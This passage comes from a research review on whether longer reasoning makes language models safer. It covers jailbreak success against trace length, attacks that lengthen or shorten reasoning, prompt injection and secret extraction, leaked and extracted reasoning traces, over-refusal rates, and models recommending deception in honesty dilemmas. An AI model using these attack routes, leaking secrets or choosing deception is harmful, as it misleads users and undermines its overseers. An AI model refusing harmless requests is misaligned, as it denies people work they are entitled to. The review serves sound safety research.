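Wang and Reid therefore built their main experiment from traces that models had written themselves. They sampled many answers to the same maths question from each of 25 models, then paired a short trace with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. A language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden. The difference in accuracy between the short and long traces estimates what the extra tokens contribute when the plan stays the same.

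The table gives this difference on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in percentage points. A positive number means the longer traces did better. In the last column, Claude Opus 4.8 judges the plans instead.

| Models | Difference (95% interval) | With the second judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled R1 models | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 |
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 |
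| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 |

The extra tokens made almost no difference for the independently trained reasoning models. Distilled R1 models gained a little, but other groups' models with the same base, teacher and training recipe did not. Chen and colleagues based their conclusion that longer reasoning is less safe on distilled R1 models, which may respond unusually to length.

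Wang and Reid then labelled what the longer trace in each pair added, without showing the labeller which trace was correct. Restating and elaborating were no more common when the longer trace was correct than when it was wrong. Checking a result was more common when the longer trace was correct, both in the distilled R1 models and in the independently trained ones. This supports the content account, since elaboration and checking both add computation but only checking was associated with correct answers.

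The design also removes a common source of error. Models write more when they have difficulty with a problem, so longer traces are often less accurate even if length itself does no harm. In Qwen3-4B, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25 before the researchers matched the plans and about zero afterwards.

Matching plans may not remove the problem entirely, because a model can follow a good plan, make a mistake and need another 500 tokens to recover. If longer traces contain more of these mistakes, the mistakes could hide a small benefit of the extra computation.

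In a separate experiment, Wang and Reid gave six models a short solution, either alone or padded with fluent but irrelevant text. The padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. Real explanations of similar length gave accuracy 2 to 25 points higher than the padded version. This also suggests that content matters, but none of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and the clearest gains from filler have come from much larger models. The largest gain from padding was statistically significant, so Wang and Reid's phrase "none of the benefit" is slightly too strong.

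### Matching plans for refusals

These results are about accuracy, and the method needs changes before it can test safety. In mathematics, two traces can follow the same plan and reach different answers because one contains an arithmetic error. With a harmful request, the plan often includes the decision whether to comply. "Explain why this is dangerous and decline" and "write the scene with the real steps" are different plans, so matching traces by their complete plans would leave only pairs with the same outcome.

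The judge should match traces by their content before the model commits to a decision, without seeing the decision or the answer. For instance, the model might interpret the locksmith request as fiction and mention burglary in two traces, but use twice as many tokens to do so in one of them.

Such pairs will often end the same way. Ri and colleagues found that the outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of a trace, even when they forced a model to continue past its natural stopping point. In a made-up example, if an experimenter collects 400 pairs and only 5% disagree, 20 useful pairs remain. If the longer trace refused in 13 of them, chance could easily produce that split. The experiment therefore needs borderline requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes helps with. It also needs harmless look-alikes to measure over-refusal.

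The experimenter would then label whether the extra tokens state a purpose, make an excuse, give a general warning or only restate the request. If computation matters by itself, there should be an effect even in pairs where the longer trace only adds a restatement. If intent inference is right, refusals of harmful requests should increase mainly where the longer trace states the purpose. If loophole search is right, compliance should increase where the longer trace adds an excuse.

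### Longer reasoning and honesty

One study, *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026), examines what the extra tokens do for honesty, a behaviour closer to safety. The models faced everyday dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises you for a colleague's analysis, and if you correct the mistake you will lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model had to recommend the honest or the deceptive option, either immediately or after reasoning for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences.

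Six open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered immediately. They became more honest when they reasoned first, and generally more honest the longer they reasoned. Gemini 3 Flash, the only closed model in the study, also became more honest with reasoning, but the choice of low, medium or high reasoning effort made a negligible difference.

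Some of the improvement may come from the instruction to reason rather than from the reasoning tokens. When reasoning changed a model's answer, the instruction was often enough to change it before the model had written anything. The trend from 1 to 64 sentences is better evidence about length, though each length also came with a different instruction. A model may also act differently from how it advises someone else to act.

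### Does the text predict the choice?

Yuan and colleagues argue that the content of the traces can't fully explain the effect, because the traces often don't reveal what the model will recommend. They took equal numbers of honest and deceptive cases from Gemma 3 27B and cut each trace just before the model stated its choice, which left about 1,000 words on average. Gemini 3 Flash then predicted the choice correctly in 97% of the honest cases and 53% of the deceptive ones. The researchers describe the second result as no better than chance.

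Written out in full, the result looks different:

| Gemma's actual choice | Gemini predicted honesty | Gemini predicted deception |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 97% | 3% |
| Deceptive | 47% | 53% |

The traces contained information about the choice. Without it, both rows would be the same, but Gemini predicted deception about 18 times as often when the choice was deceptive as when it was not. Its predictions of deception were right about 95% of the time, and its overall accuracy was 75%. In signal detection terms, d′ is about 2, which is a substantial ability to tell the cases apart, although Gemini was biased against predicting deception.

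In a replication, the researchers cut the reasoning traces of three models at 1,000 words, and Gemini identified 70% to 81% of the deceptive cases. Some of the shortened traces still revealed the decision, so we can't tell from this result how much the earlier deliberation alone revealed.

A reasoning trace might affect the model's choice even if nobody could predict the choice from reading it. Most of Gemma's traces list the advantages and disadvantages of both options. In one example, a babysitter has secretly given a vegetarian couple's child a chicken sandwich and must decide whether to lie and claim to have eaten it. Before the cut, the trace mentions that lying would protect the child and might save the job. After the cut, Gemma recommends lying and gives those two reasons. Someone reading only the text before the cut can't tell how much weight Gemma will give these reasons, but the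 recommendation may still depend on the trace mentioning them.

A trace that predicts the answer doesn't necessarily influence it either, since a model could reach its answer early and write a trace to fit. Editing the traces, as in the remove-and-supply test, would show whether the text affects the answer.

### Are dishonest answers less stable?

Yuan and colleagues propose a third account. They suggest that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones, so anything that disturbs the model, including each sentence of reasoning, tends to move it towards honesty. On this account, neither argument nor better calculation is the main cause of the shift.

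To see how this could work, suppose that after each sentence, a model leaning towards honesty switches to deception with probability *a*, and one leaning towards deception switches to honesty with probability *b*. The share of honest answers then moves towards *b* / (*a* + *b*), and each sentence closes a fraction *a* + *b* of the remaining gap. Compliance followed the same kind of curve in the model of loophole search.

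With invented values of 1% for *a*, 9% for *b* and 80% for initial honesty, honesty rises to 83% after 4 sentences and 88% after 16, then levels off at 90%. In this example, longer reasoning makes the model more honest even if no sentence contains a good argument.

In support of this account, Yuan and colleagues report that deceptive answers changed much more often than honest ones when they sampled the model again, paraphrased the dilemma or added random noise to the model's activations. The resampling result is weaker evidence than it looks, because resampling tends to change a larger share of whichever kind of answer is rarer. Suppose a model answers 1,000 dilemmas twice and is honest 80% of the time. Both answers come from the same process, so on average as many dilemmas change from honest to deceptive as from deceptive to honest. If 80 change in each direction, that is 10% of the 800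 honest answers and 40% of the 200 deceptive ones.

Paraphrasing probably has much the same problem. Some paraphrases also swapped the order of the options, and the models tended to favour the last one. The noise test seems stronger, but adding noise during reasoning makes the model write a different trace, which is similar to resampling. When the models had to answer immediately, noise mostly had no effect. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to adding the noise only once instead of at every step.

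Their most direct evidence comes from blending a model's internal states at the ends of two traces that had led to the same choice. In Gemma 3 12B, the choice stayed the same throughout the blend for all 192 honest pairs, but for only 161 of 192 deceptive pairs. In Olmo 3 7B, it stayed the same for all the honest pairs and only half the deceptive ones. Two smaller models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, showed a difference only with added noise. Deceptive answers therefore seem more fragile in some models, and not only because they are rare.

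Even if an answer is fragile, the content of the reasoning could still matter, because an argument could be what changes the answer. A better test would replace the model's reasoning with an equally long discussion of an unrelated dilemma. Honesty should still rise if any disturbance can change the answer, but it should rise much less if the arguments matter. The unrelated discussion would need to be neutral about honesty, or it could remind the model to tell the truth.

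The stability account could also apply to refusals. If refusing is the more stable response in one model and complying in another, longer reasoning would make the first safer and the second less safe, without either model reasoning any better. An experimenter could make the model answer after every sentence of short traces, count how often it switches in each direction, and use those rates to predict how often it refuses after longer traces. If 3% of compliant answers and 1% of refusals switch at each sentence, the refusal rate should level off at 75%. A correct prediction would not show what causes the switches, so the experiment would also need the unrelated discussion as a control.

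## Explanations that do not depend on what the extra reasoning does

In all the explanations so far, including the one about unstable answers, the extra reasoning changes the model's final answer. Results on reasoning length could also arise without such a change. The model may settle on its answer before it starts to reason. Difficult prompts may cause both long traces and failures. Or the grader may count harmful text in a trace even when the final answer is a refusal.

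### A decision that shows before the reasoning starts

Mohammad and Bayazıt could tell from a model's activations whether a prompt was harmful. Ri and colleagues used activations to predict whether the model would refuse. They sampled one response per prompt, labeled its final answer as a refusal or not by a vote of four safety classifiers, and recorded the model's activations at the first token of the reasoning trace. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict that label from those activations alone.

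A probe's AUROC is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5, and these probes scored between 0.84 and 0.95. When used to classify each prompt as refused or answered, they were right 76% to 88% of the time, averaged over the two classes. A probe given only the text of the first token did little better than chance, so the signal was in the activations. It was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply just before the response began.

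Ri and colleagues also measured how early the outcome settles. For each prompt, they sampled eight traces, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from each cut. If *q* is the share of those eight answers that refuse, the *continuation variance* is the average over traces of

4*q*(1 − *q*).

The value is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. If seven refuse and one complies, *q* is 0.875 and the value is 4 × 0.875 × 0.125, or about 0.44. A model that tossed a fair coin for every answer would average 0.875, because eight tosses often split unevenly. The values for all four models were already below 0.2 at the 20% cut and fell further at later cuts.

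A coin toss is a weak baseline, though, because models respond to many benchmark prompts the same way every time, so the variance may have been low before the reasoning began. If the model has to answer directly from each cut, as it did in the researchers' other truncation tests, the measure also shows only whether answers from the same cut agree with each other, not whether they agree with answers from a later cut. For example, if the model refused every time at 20% of the trace and complied every time at 60%, the variance would be zero at both points.

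A second test partly fills that gap. Three language models labelled each sentence of a trace as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Only 15% to 34% of traces switched between refusal and compliance at least once. For each switch, the researchers sampled 100 final answers from just before it and 100 from just after. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the answers, and about three-quarters came when at least 95% of the answers already had the same outcome.

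However, "no significant effect" does not rule out a real effect, because a test with 100 answers on each side would usually miss a shift from 50% to 60%. The models also made one change that did affect the answers for every five to eleven traces, and these changes nearly always moved the answers in the direction the text suggested. Such changes are rare, but they are enough to move an attack success rate by several percentage points.

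### How much the trace adds to the prompt

Yamaguchi and colleagues made the missing comparison with the variation before any reasoning, and found that answers varied less once the reasoning trace was fixed. The table gives the average standard deviations of their compliance scores, which range from 0 to 1.

| Model | Same prompt | Same prompt and trace |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, 8 billion parameters | 0.212 | 0.108 |
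| Distilled R1, 7 billion parameters | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of each drop comes from sample size. The first column uses up to 25 answers per prompt and the second only five per trace, and small samples often miss the rarer outcome. Suppose every answer to a prompt had a 10% chance of being a refusal, regardless of the trace. The average standard deviation would be about 0.28 with 25 answers and 0.17 with five, a drop of nearly 40%, which is about the size of Qwen3-8B's drop, even though the trace had no effect.

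Results for individual prompts are more convincing. The 8-billion-parameter distilled model produced five reasoning traces for a request to educate someone on identity theft. All ten answers from each trace received the same score, which was 0 for three of the traces and 1 for the other two. The score therefore depended on the trace and not on the prompt alone. Every model had some prompts like this, and small samples can't produce such a pattern.

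In both studies, the early part of a trace usually settles the outcome, but the outcome could still be open when the trace begins. The first fifth of a 1,000-token trace is 200 tokens, enough to restate a request and write the kind of key sentence that Zhou and colleagues found.

Ri and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B's answers were largely settled 20% of the way through the trace, as in the other models, while Yamaguchi and colleagues saw them settle gradually. The choice of prompts probably explains this apparent disagreement. Yamaguchi and colleagues resampled only prompts on which the trace mattered, while Ri and colleagues pooled thousands of prompts, most of which probably had a predictable outcome. A model could have a settled response to most requests and use its reasoning to decide only the few borderline ones. If so, an average over all prompts would hide most of the effect of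 reasoning, and reasoning length could matter on the borderline prompts.

### Why a readable decision isn't a fixed one

A model's activations at the end of a prompt are the same every time it processes that prompt, so a probe on those activations makes the same prediction for every trace that could follow. The first token of the trace adds little information because it hardly predicts the outcome. At best, then, an early probe can predict how often the model refuses a given prompt.

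Suppose a hypothetical model refuses half of all prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A probe that can tell the two halves apart will predict refusal correctly 90% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.90, which is about as good as the real probes. Yet for every prompt, one trace in ten will contradict the probe's prediction.

Even a perfect prediction wouldn't show that the reasoning had no effect. A teacher can predict that a good pupil will get 12 × 13 right, but the pupil still has to do the multiplication. Yamaguchi and colleagues similarly note about their own test that a model may decide during its trace and still reach the same decision every time.

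To find out whether a decision is fixed, someone has to interfere with it. Chen and colleagues did so by switching reasoning off in distilled R1 models, which sharply reduced attack success. Ri and colleagues found that refusals and compliances were already easy to separate at the first token in two distilled R1 models. So an outcome can be readable at the start of the trace and still depend heavily on whether there is a trace. (The empty reasoning block may itself act as a cue to refuse, as it seems to in Qwen3, but then the decision still wasn't fixed by the prompt.)

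Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, interfered with the early signal directly. They studied a different decision, whether a model calls a software tool or answers without one. In Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, a probe predicted the choice before any reasoning with an AUROC above 0.90. This early prediction matched the probe's prediction at the end of the trace more than 80% of the time, so the choice may have changed during reasoning in up to 20% of cases.

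They then added or subtracted the direction in the activations that separated the two choices. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether they added or subtracted the direction. Using an unrelated direction reversed none. In one case, a user asked the model to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The unaltered model explained that it couldn't play the song, while the altered one reasoned that the volume tool must be what the user wanted and set it to 100.

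Qwen3-4B was easier to push with reasoning on than off. On one benchmark, the strongest push towards calling a tool worked in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. So the reasoning amplified the push instead of correcting it, much as it does when a model reasons its way into helping with a harmful request. However, the researchers kept up the push while the model was writing, so they changed more than the initial signal. Yang and colleagues separated the effect of the activations from that of the trace's text in a distilled R1 model, and found that both help to maintain a refusal.

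### Cutting, stretching and interrupting the trace

Ri and colleagues also changed the length of the trace. They cut traces to a fraction of their natural length and made the model answer. They lengthened traces by blocking the token that ends the reasoning, so the model had to continue. Lengthening made little difference. This is some evidence against any account in which more tokens always mean more safety or more danger, although a model forced past its natural stopping point may not write anything useful.

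Cutting the traces short did change the results, in the same pattern as the comparison of reasoning on and off. As traces approached their natural length, most of the models complied more with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. One study therefore produced both of the conflicting curves, which suggests that some of the conflict in the literature comes from how reasoning changes each model's willingness to answer any request, harmful or not. But if that willingness changes along the trace, the prompt does not fully determine the outcome.

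The researchers also tried three published defences that interrupt the trace:

- SafePath opens the trace with the sentence "Let's think about safety first."
- Progressive self-reflection (PSR) stops the model every 32 tokens to ask whether its text is harmful. If the model says yes, the program discards the passage and has the model write it again.
- SafeRemind inserts a question about harmful content, up to three times, when the model suddenly becomes more certain of its next words.

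Ri and colleagues conclude that these methods either do little or reduce attack success while increasing over-refusal. This describes the two rates fairly, but it doesn't settle whether the models got better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, which d′ measures. The table shows the results for SafePath, with d′ calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Attack success | Over-refusal | d′ |
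|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 68.2% | 6.0% → 13.5% | 0.43 → 0.63 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 30.7% | 21.2% → 49.1% | 0.26 → 0.53 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 31.9% | 38.5% → 71.9% | 0.36 → −0.11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 22.5% | 44.9% → 48.8% | 0.76 → 0.79 |

Olmo became more cautious, but its ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones also roughly doubled, from a very low level. The other two methods had similar effects on Olmo. Phi became worse at telling the prompts apart, and with SafePath it refused harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones. The harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections, both chosen to be hard, so the absolute values of d′ mean little. The changes in d′ are more informative, and they don't support the general claim that inserted text only makes models more cautious.

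These results also count against the view that the prompt fixes the decision. A one-sentence warning at the start of the reasoning trace cut attack success against Olmo by 40 points. Ri and colleagues can reply that the model then continues the trace in line with the warning, which fits their view of reasoning as completing a prefix. But PSR rewrites passages during the reasoning rather than opening with a warning, and it still lowered attack success against Olmo from 70.6% to 38.0%.

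All four models are open and of moderate size. The closed models with the clearest gains from longer reasoning may use their traces differently. Of the four, only GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policies, was successfully attacked less often when it reasoned more.

### Difficult prompts as a common cause

A trace may also be long because the prompt is difficult, as is often the case in mathematics. If prompts that are hard to interpret both lengthen the trace and fool the model more often, attacks will succeed more often when traces are longer, even if length itself has no effect.

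Suppose 100 attacks are simple and 100 are elaborate. Simple attacks succeed 5% of the time and elaborate ones 40%, regardless of how long the reasoning trace is. The model writes a long trace for 10 of the simple attacks and 80 of the elaborate ones. Attacks then succeed about 11% of the time when the trace is short and 36% when it is long. Shortening every trace would not change how often attacks succeed, but someone who saw only those two percentages might conclude that long reasoning triples the risk.

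The clearest sign of such a pattern is in the OpenAI study that people cite for the benefits of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues requested a level of effort, but the amount of reasoning the model did still varied. At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in cases around the median.

The researchers call this "nerd sniping". They suggest that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops, and that an attacker could cause this on purpose. The attacking language model in their study had already found a version of this attack, which distracted the target model and sometimes made it reason for an abnormally long time.

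Loops are one possible reason, but the comparison can't show that the extra reasoning caused the failures. The cases with the most reasoning may have involved harder problems or stronger attacks. Some attacks, such as those that optimised the input vectors directly, themselves lengthened the trace. The "think less" attack instead filled the prompt with 64 examples to make the model reason less, and it was notably effective against o1-mini. Successful attacks can therefore come with unusually long or unusually short traces, so the length of a trace partly reflects what the attacker did.

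*How Much Thinking is Enough?*, a 2026 comparison of several reasoning models, sorted each model's answers to the MATH-500 mathematics problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 got 93.3% right in its best group, which was of below-average length, and 44.4% in the longest. A distilled 7-billion-parameter version fell from 91.1% to 24.4%. QwQ and Qwen3, which routinely write long traces, showed essentially no decline. For R1 models, an unusually long trace seems to be a sign that something has gone wrong, which is another reason not to generalise from them.

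*D-REX* (2025), a benchmark for detecting deceptive reasoning, found that models that tended to write longer traces were also easier to jailbreak. But when responses were grouped by the actual length of their traces, there was no consistent trend. The models probably differed in something else, such as their safety training, that affected both length and vulnerability.

### Holding the prompt fixed

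Comparing long and short traces for the same prompt controls for the difficulty of the question. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) did this for ten models on mathematics and science questions. Shorter traces were still more accurate, especially on harder questions, so difficulty can't be the only reason that longer traces are less accurate.

But difficulty can also arise partway through a trace, when a model has to recover from a mistake. The same study found that the share of steps in abandoned lines of reasoning predicted errors better than length did. When the researchers removed a failed line from traces that had led to a wrong answer, accuracy rose substantially. The failed attempts apparently caused errors and also made the traces longer. Wang and Reid's method of pairing traces that follow the same plan removes more of this problem, but not all of it.

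The measured effect of length also depends on the choice of prompts. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) measured length relative to the usual length of a correct answer to the same question. On questions that the model sometimes got right, accuracy was highest at about that length or slightly below it, and fell on either side. On the easiest and hardest questions, length made little difference. If safety works the same way, a benchmark full of requests that a model always refuses or always grants will show no effect of length, even if reasoning changes how the model handles borderline requests.

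None of this explains the results of the two studies at the centre of the disagreement. Zaremba and colleagues set the effort level, and Chen and colleagues set the cap on the trace. Both used the same kinds of prompts at every setting, so harder prompts can't account for the difference between settings. Common causes are a much bigger problem for studies that don't set the reasoning length and then compare safe and harmful responses.

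A cap still leaves a smaller version of the problem. A limit of 1,024 tokens has no effect on a trace that would have ended after 300. Lowering the cap affects the prompts with the longest traces first, and these may be the most difficult. The slope of the curve at a given cap therefore describes only the prompts that the cap affects, and this set grows as the cap falls.

### More text, more places to fail

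The last explanation is that a longer trace gives the model more chances to write something harmful, which matters when other people can read the trace. A user of an open model can see everything it writes, so a recipe for a poison in the trace is available even if the final answer is a refusal.

Wu and colleagues put this as a formula. Suppose each token has a probability *p* of being "malicious", meaning that it reveals a secret or breaks a policy, given that no earlier token was. The chance that one token is safe is 1 − *p*. The chance that *L* tokens in a row are all safe is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *L* times, so the chance of at least one malicious token is

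1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*.

If the risk is sometimes higher than *p* but never lower, this is a lower bound. With *p* = 0.0005, or one token in 2,000, the bound is about 22% for a 500-token trace and 86% for a 4,000-token trace.

One part of the argument needs no assumption about *p*. Extending a trace can't remove anything from it, so a secret in the first 500 tokens is still there after 4,000. A grader who looks for any malicious token will therefore never rate a trace safer after it grows, even if the model spends the extra tokens deciding to refuse. The measure fixes the direction of the effect, so experiments that use it can only find the effect's size.

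The size of the effect depends on the doubtful assumption that the risk never falls to zero. A model that has decided to refuse will probably spend the rest of the trace planning a polite reply, and harmful sentences tend to come in clusters. Suppose the risk is 0.005 per token in one trace out of ten and zero in the other nine. The average risk at the start is still 0.0005, but the chance that a trace contains a malicious token is about 9% by 500 tokens and cannot exceed 10%, however long the traces become.

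Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the risk per token is not constant. On harmful requests, robustness measured on the trace fell by 20% to 40% as the budget grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If 1% of traces had contained something malicious at 100 tokens, a constant risk per token would have raised that to about 80% at 16,000. The formula suits leaked secrets much better than harmful instructions, because a single token can give away a password, while explaining how to build a weapon takes many.

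### Scoring the answer and scoring the trace

The study's main contribution is to compare two ways of grading the same kinds of attack. The researchers either graded only the final answer, or ignored the answer and checked whether the trace contained malicious text. They tested prompt injection, harmful requests and *prompt extraction*, in which an attacker tries to make the model reveal a secret key from its instructions. The table shows the share of attacks that the model resisted in the examples they report.

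| Attack | Grading the answer | Grading the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | QwQ-32B: about 35% → 75% | 14-billion distilled R1: about 90% → below 20% |
| Prompt extraction | QwQ-32B: about 60% → 80% | 14-billion distilled R1: down by roughly 60% |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B: about 70% throughout | Reasoning models: down by 20% to 40% |

Most of these budgets run from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The examples in the two columns come from different models, but averages over all 12 models show the same pattern. With more reasoning, final answers became safer or stayed the same, while traces became less safe. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains in the answers to explicit rules in the prompt, such as a rule against following any other instructions in the data. A model with a larger reasoning budget was more likely to notice and apply those rules.

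The researchers acknowledge that how much the decline in the traces matters depends on the attack. In prompt extraction, a secret that appears in a visible trace has leaked. In harmful requests, a trace can contain usable instructions. The decline matters least in prompt injection, which has the largest reported drop, because the attacker usually wants to change the model's final action, and a trace that considers the planted instruction and then rejects it has done no harm.

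Other researchers now grade both the reasoning trace and the final answer. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark with 5,000 responses from four reasoning models, labels 46% of the traces and 45% of the final answers as unsafe, but an unsafe trace did not always lead to an unsafe answer. *Chain of Risk* (2026) scores the two separately against 20 safety principles, because harmful reasoning can precede a harmless-looking answer, or the reverse. When a study of an open model reports that longer reasoning is less safe, the first thing to check is whether the grader read the trace. Ri and colleagues and Yamaguchi and colleagues graded only final answers, so grading of the trace can't explain their results.

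Hiding the trace doesn't remove the problem entirely, because many models can now use tools while they reason, and an action taken mid-trace has consequences whether or not anyone reads the text. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call software functions from within their reasoning. As the reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that Phi-4-Reasoning resisted fell from 100% to about 87%. These models had no real tools, so the test is only a rough guide to models that do. But when a model can act while it reasons, the argument that a longer trace gives it more places to fail applies even if the trace is hidden, because a later decision to refuse can't take back an email the model has already sent.

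Attackers can sometimes extract a hidden trace as well. In a competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI, contestants tried to make o1-preview and o1-mini reveal their reasoning. Both models did so at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

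## Matching each explanation to the experiment that would test it

Most of the explanations fit at least one published curve of attack success against reasoning length, but their predictions differ when an experimenter changes something other than length and holds the rest fixed. The table below gives their predictions for seven interventions on disguised requests. Each prediction is for the explanation in its simplest form, with no other at work.

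The interventions don't all share a baseline:

- **Longer reasoning:** a long trace in the model's own words, compared with a short one. The grader counts harmful text in the trace as well as in the answer.
- **Filler:** a short trace followed by filler up to the long length, compared with the short trace alone.
- **Stated intent:** a short trace plus one sentence giving the request's purpose, compared with the short trace alone.
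- **Gap closed:** a long trace compared with a short one, both under a rule that leaves no room for argument.
- **Request restated:** a long trace followed by a word-for-word copy of the request, compared with a long trace followed by unrelated text of the same length.
- **Long-trace training:** long traces from a model whose safety training used long traces, compared with long traces from a copy that learned the same refusals with short ones.
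- **Answer alone:** a long trace compared with a short one, with the grader ignoring the trace.

| Explanation | Longer reasoning | Filler | Stated intent | Gap closed | Request restated | Long-trace training | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent inference | fall | stay | fall | stay | stay | stay | fall |
| Prompt drift | stay | stay | fall | stay | stay | stay | stay |
| Trace drift | rise | rise | stay | rise | fall if attention fades, otherwise stay | fall if coverage is lacking | rise |
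| Loophole search | rise | stay | stay | stay | stay | stay | rise |
| Compute account | fall | fall | stay | fall | stay | stay | fall |
| Stability account | fall* | fall* | stay | fall* | stay | stay | fall* |
| Early decision | stay | stay | stay | stay | stay | stay | stay |
| Prompt difficulty | stay | stay | stay | stay | stay | stay | stay |
| Exposure | rise | stay | stay | rise | stay | fall | stay |

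\* If refusing is the model's more stable response. If complying is more stable, the prediction is a rise.

Prompt drift predicts a fall when the experimenter states the intent, because stating it plainly puts an unfamiliar request into words that safety training covered. It predicts "stay" under longer reasoning, based on the hypothesis of McDonald and colleagues that extra computation helps little when training data doesn't resemble the parts of the input. Intent inference predicts that length has no effect once the gap is closed, because a rule against lock-opening instructions in any context makes the user's purpose irrelevant.

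The row for early decision is based on the assumption that the prompt fixes the outcome. A looser version, closer to what Ri and colleagues describe, is that the model continues in line with however its trace begins, which predicts a fall when the opening states a harmful purpose.

A "stay" is informative only for borderline requests. Real models may also fit several rows. For example, a model that both infers intent and searches for loopholes could show no effect of length because the two effects cancel.

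### Where the explanations part

Nearly all published studies run only the test in the first column, which sorts the explanations into three groups. Attack success should fall if intent inference or the compute account is right, and usually if the stability account is. It should rise if trace drift, loophole search or exposure is right, and stay the same if any of the other three is. The result determines which experiment to run next.

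If attack success falls, the natural next step is to test filler and a stated intent, because intent inference and the compute account make opposite predictions about both. Running only one of these tests is risky because a null result would be ambiguous. If filler has no effect, the model may be unable to compute over it. If a stated intent has no effect, the model may have recognised the purpose but failed to act on it. This second possibility is plausible because *SafeDepth* found that skipping a single later layer sometimes turned a refusal into compliance, even though harmful intent was already readable inside the model.

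If attack success rises, the easiest next step is to grade the same outputs again while ignoring the traces, which requires no new runs. If the rise disappears, exposure explains it. If the rise remains, a test with filler can distinguish trace drift from loophole search. A row of dots is unlike any normal trace but contains no argument for helping, so it should raise attack success under trace drift but not under loophole search.

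Closing the gap also separates these two explanations, unless the model makes excuses that ignore the rule. Excuses would be a better explanation than trace drift or real gaps in the policy if longer reasoning raised attack success under both the open and the closed rule, filler didn't, and the rise remained when the grader scored only the answers.

Restating the request and training on long traces are useful mainly for finding out which kind of trace drift is responsible. The training experiment needs the most care, because safety training can change a model's general willingness to answer in either direction. Ri and colleagues fine-tuned several models on STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety policies:

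| Model | Attack success | Over-refusal | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 41.0% | 6.0% → 45.5% | 0.43 → 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 71.7% | 44.9% → 14.8% | 0.76 → 0.47 |

The same data made one model far more cautious and the other far less cautious, and neither became better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, as measured by d′ values calculated from the published rates. The baseline for long-trace training is therefore a copy trained on short traces, not the original model.

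Both sets of traces should also come from the same source. Ri and colleagues found that training on a model's own traces preserved the early signal of refusal in its activations, while training on other models' traces weakened it.

If attack success stays the same, a stated intent can separate prompt drift from early decision and prompt difficulty. No other column does.

### Pairs that no column separates

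Two pairs of explanations have identical rows. The first pair is the compute account and the stability account, whose rows match for models in which refusing is the more stable response. Extra computation and repeated disturbance both push such a model towards refusal, whether the added tokens are reasoning or filler.

One way to separate the compute and stability explanations is to put the filler before the request. The compute explanation then predicts no benefit, while the stability explanation allows one if the filler disturbs the model enough. A second way is to force an answer after every sentence of the reasoning trace and measure how many sentences each answer lasts. If each sentence had the same small chance of changing the answer, answers would last about as long late in the trace as early on.

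Yuan and colleagues made this kind of measurement on moral dilemmas in which reasoning had changed the model's choice. Runs of honest answers lasted longer than runs of deceptive ones, as the stability account predicts. Both kinds of run also tended to get longer as the trace went on, honest runs more strongly (average rank correlation 0.77) than deceptive ones (0.57). This trend doesn't fit a constant chance of switching. It suggests that something builds up during the trace, perhaps an argument for one option or just commitment to it. Part of the trend may come from using only traces that end with a different answer from the one they started with, since these will often have a long final run.

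Yuan and colleagues also compared the dilemmas on which different models switched from deception to honesty. Of the dilemmas on which at least one of two models switched, both switched on an average of 17%. Yuan and colleagues take this low overlap as a sign that the benefit depends more on each model's tendencies than on the dilemma. If some dilemmas needed more computation than others, we might expect more overlap. However, if two models each switched on a random 10% of dilemmas, the overlap by the same measure would be only about 5%, so 17% could be well above chance.

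Early decision and prompt difficulty also have identical rows, because both predict that setting the length will change nothing. But if difficult prompts cause both long traces and failures, attacks should succeed more often on prompts that naturally get long traces, which early decision alone doesn't predict. An experimenter can check this by recording natural trace lengths first and then setting the length on the same prompts. Both explanations may be true, since a model could decide early and decide badly on difficult prompts.

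### What each way of changing length also changes

The table treats longer reasoning as a single intervention, but every practical way of changing length changes something else too. Requesting a certain length in the prompt is the easiest method, and a poor one. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, asked two models to keep their reasoning within a budget on school mathematics problems:

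| Tokens requested | Tokens used by Qwen3-8B | Tokens used by Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 397 |
| 512 | 667 | 479 |
| 1,024 | 735 | 565 |

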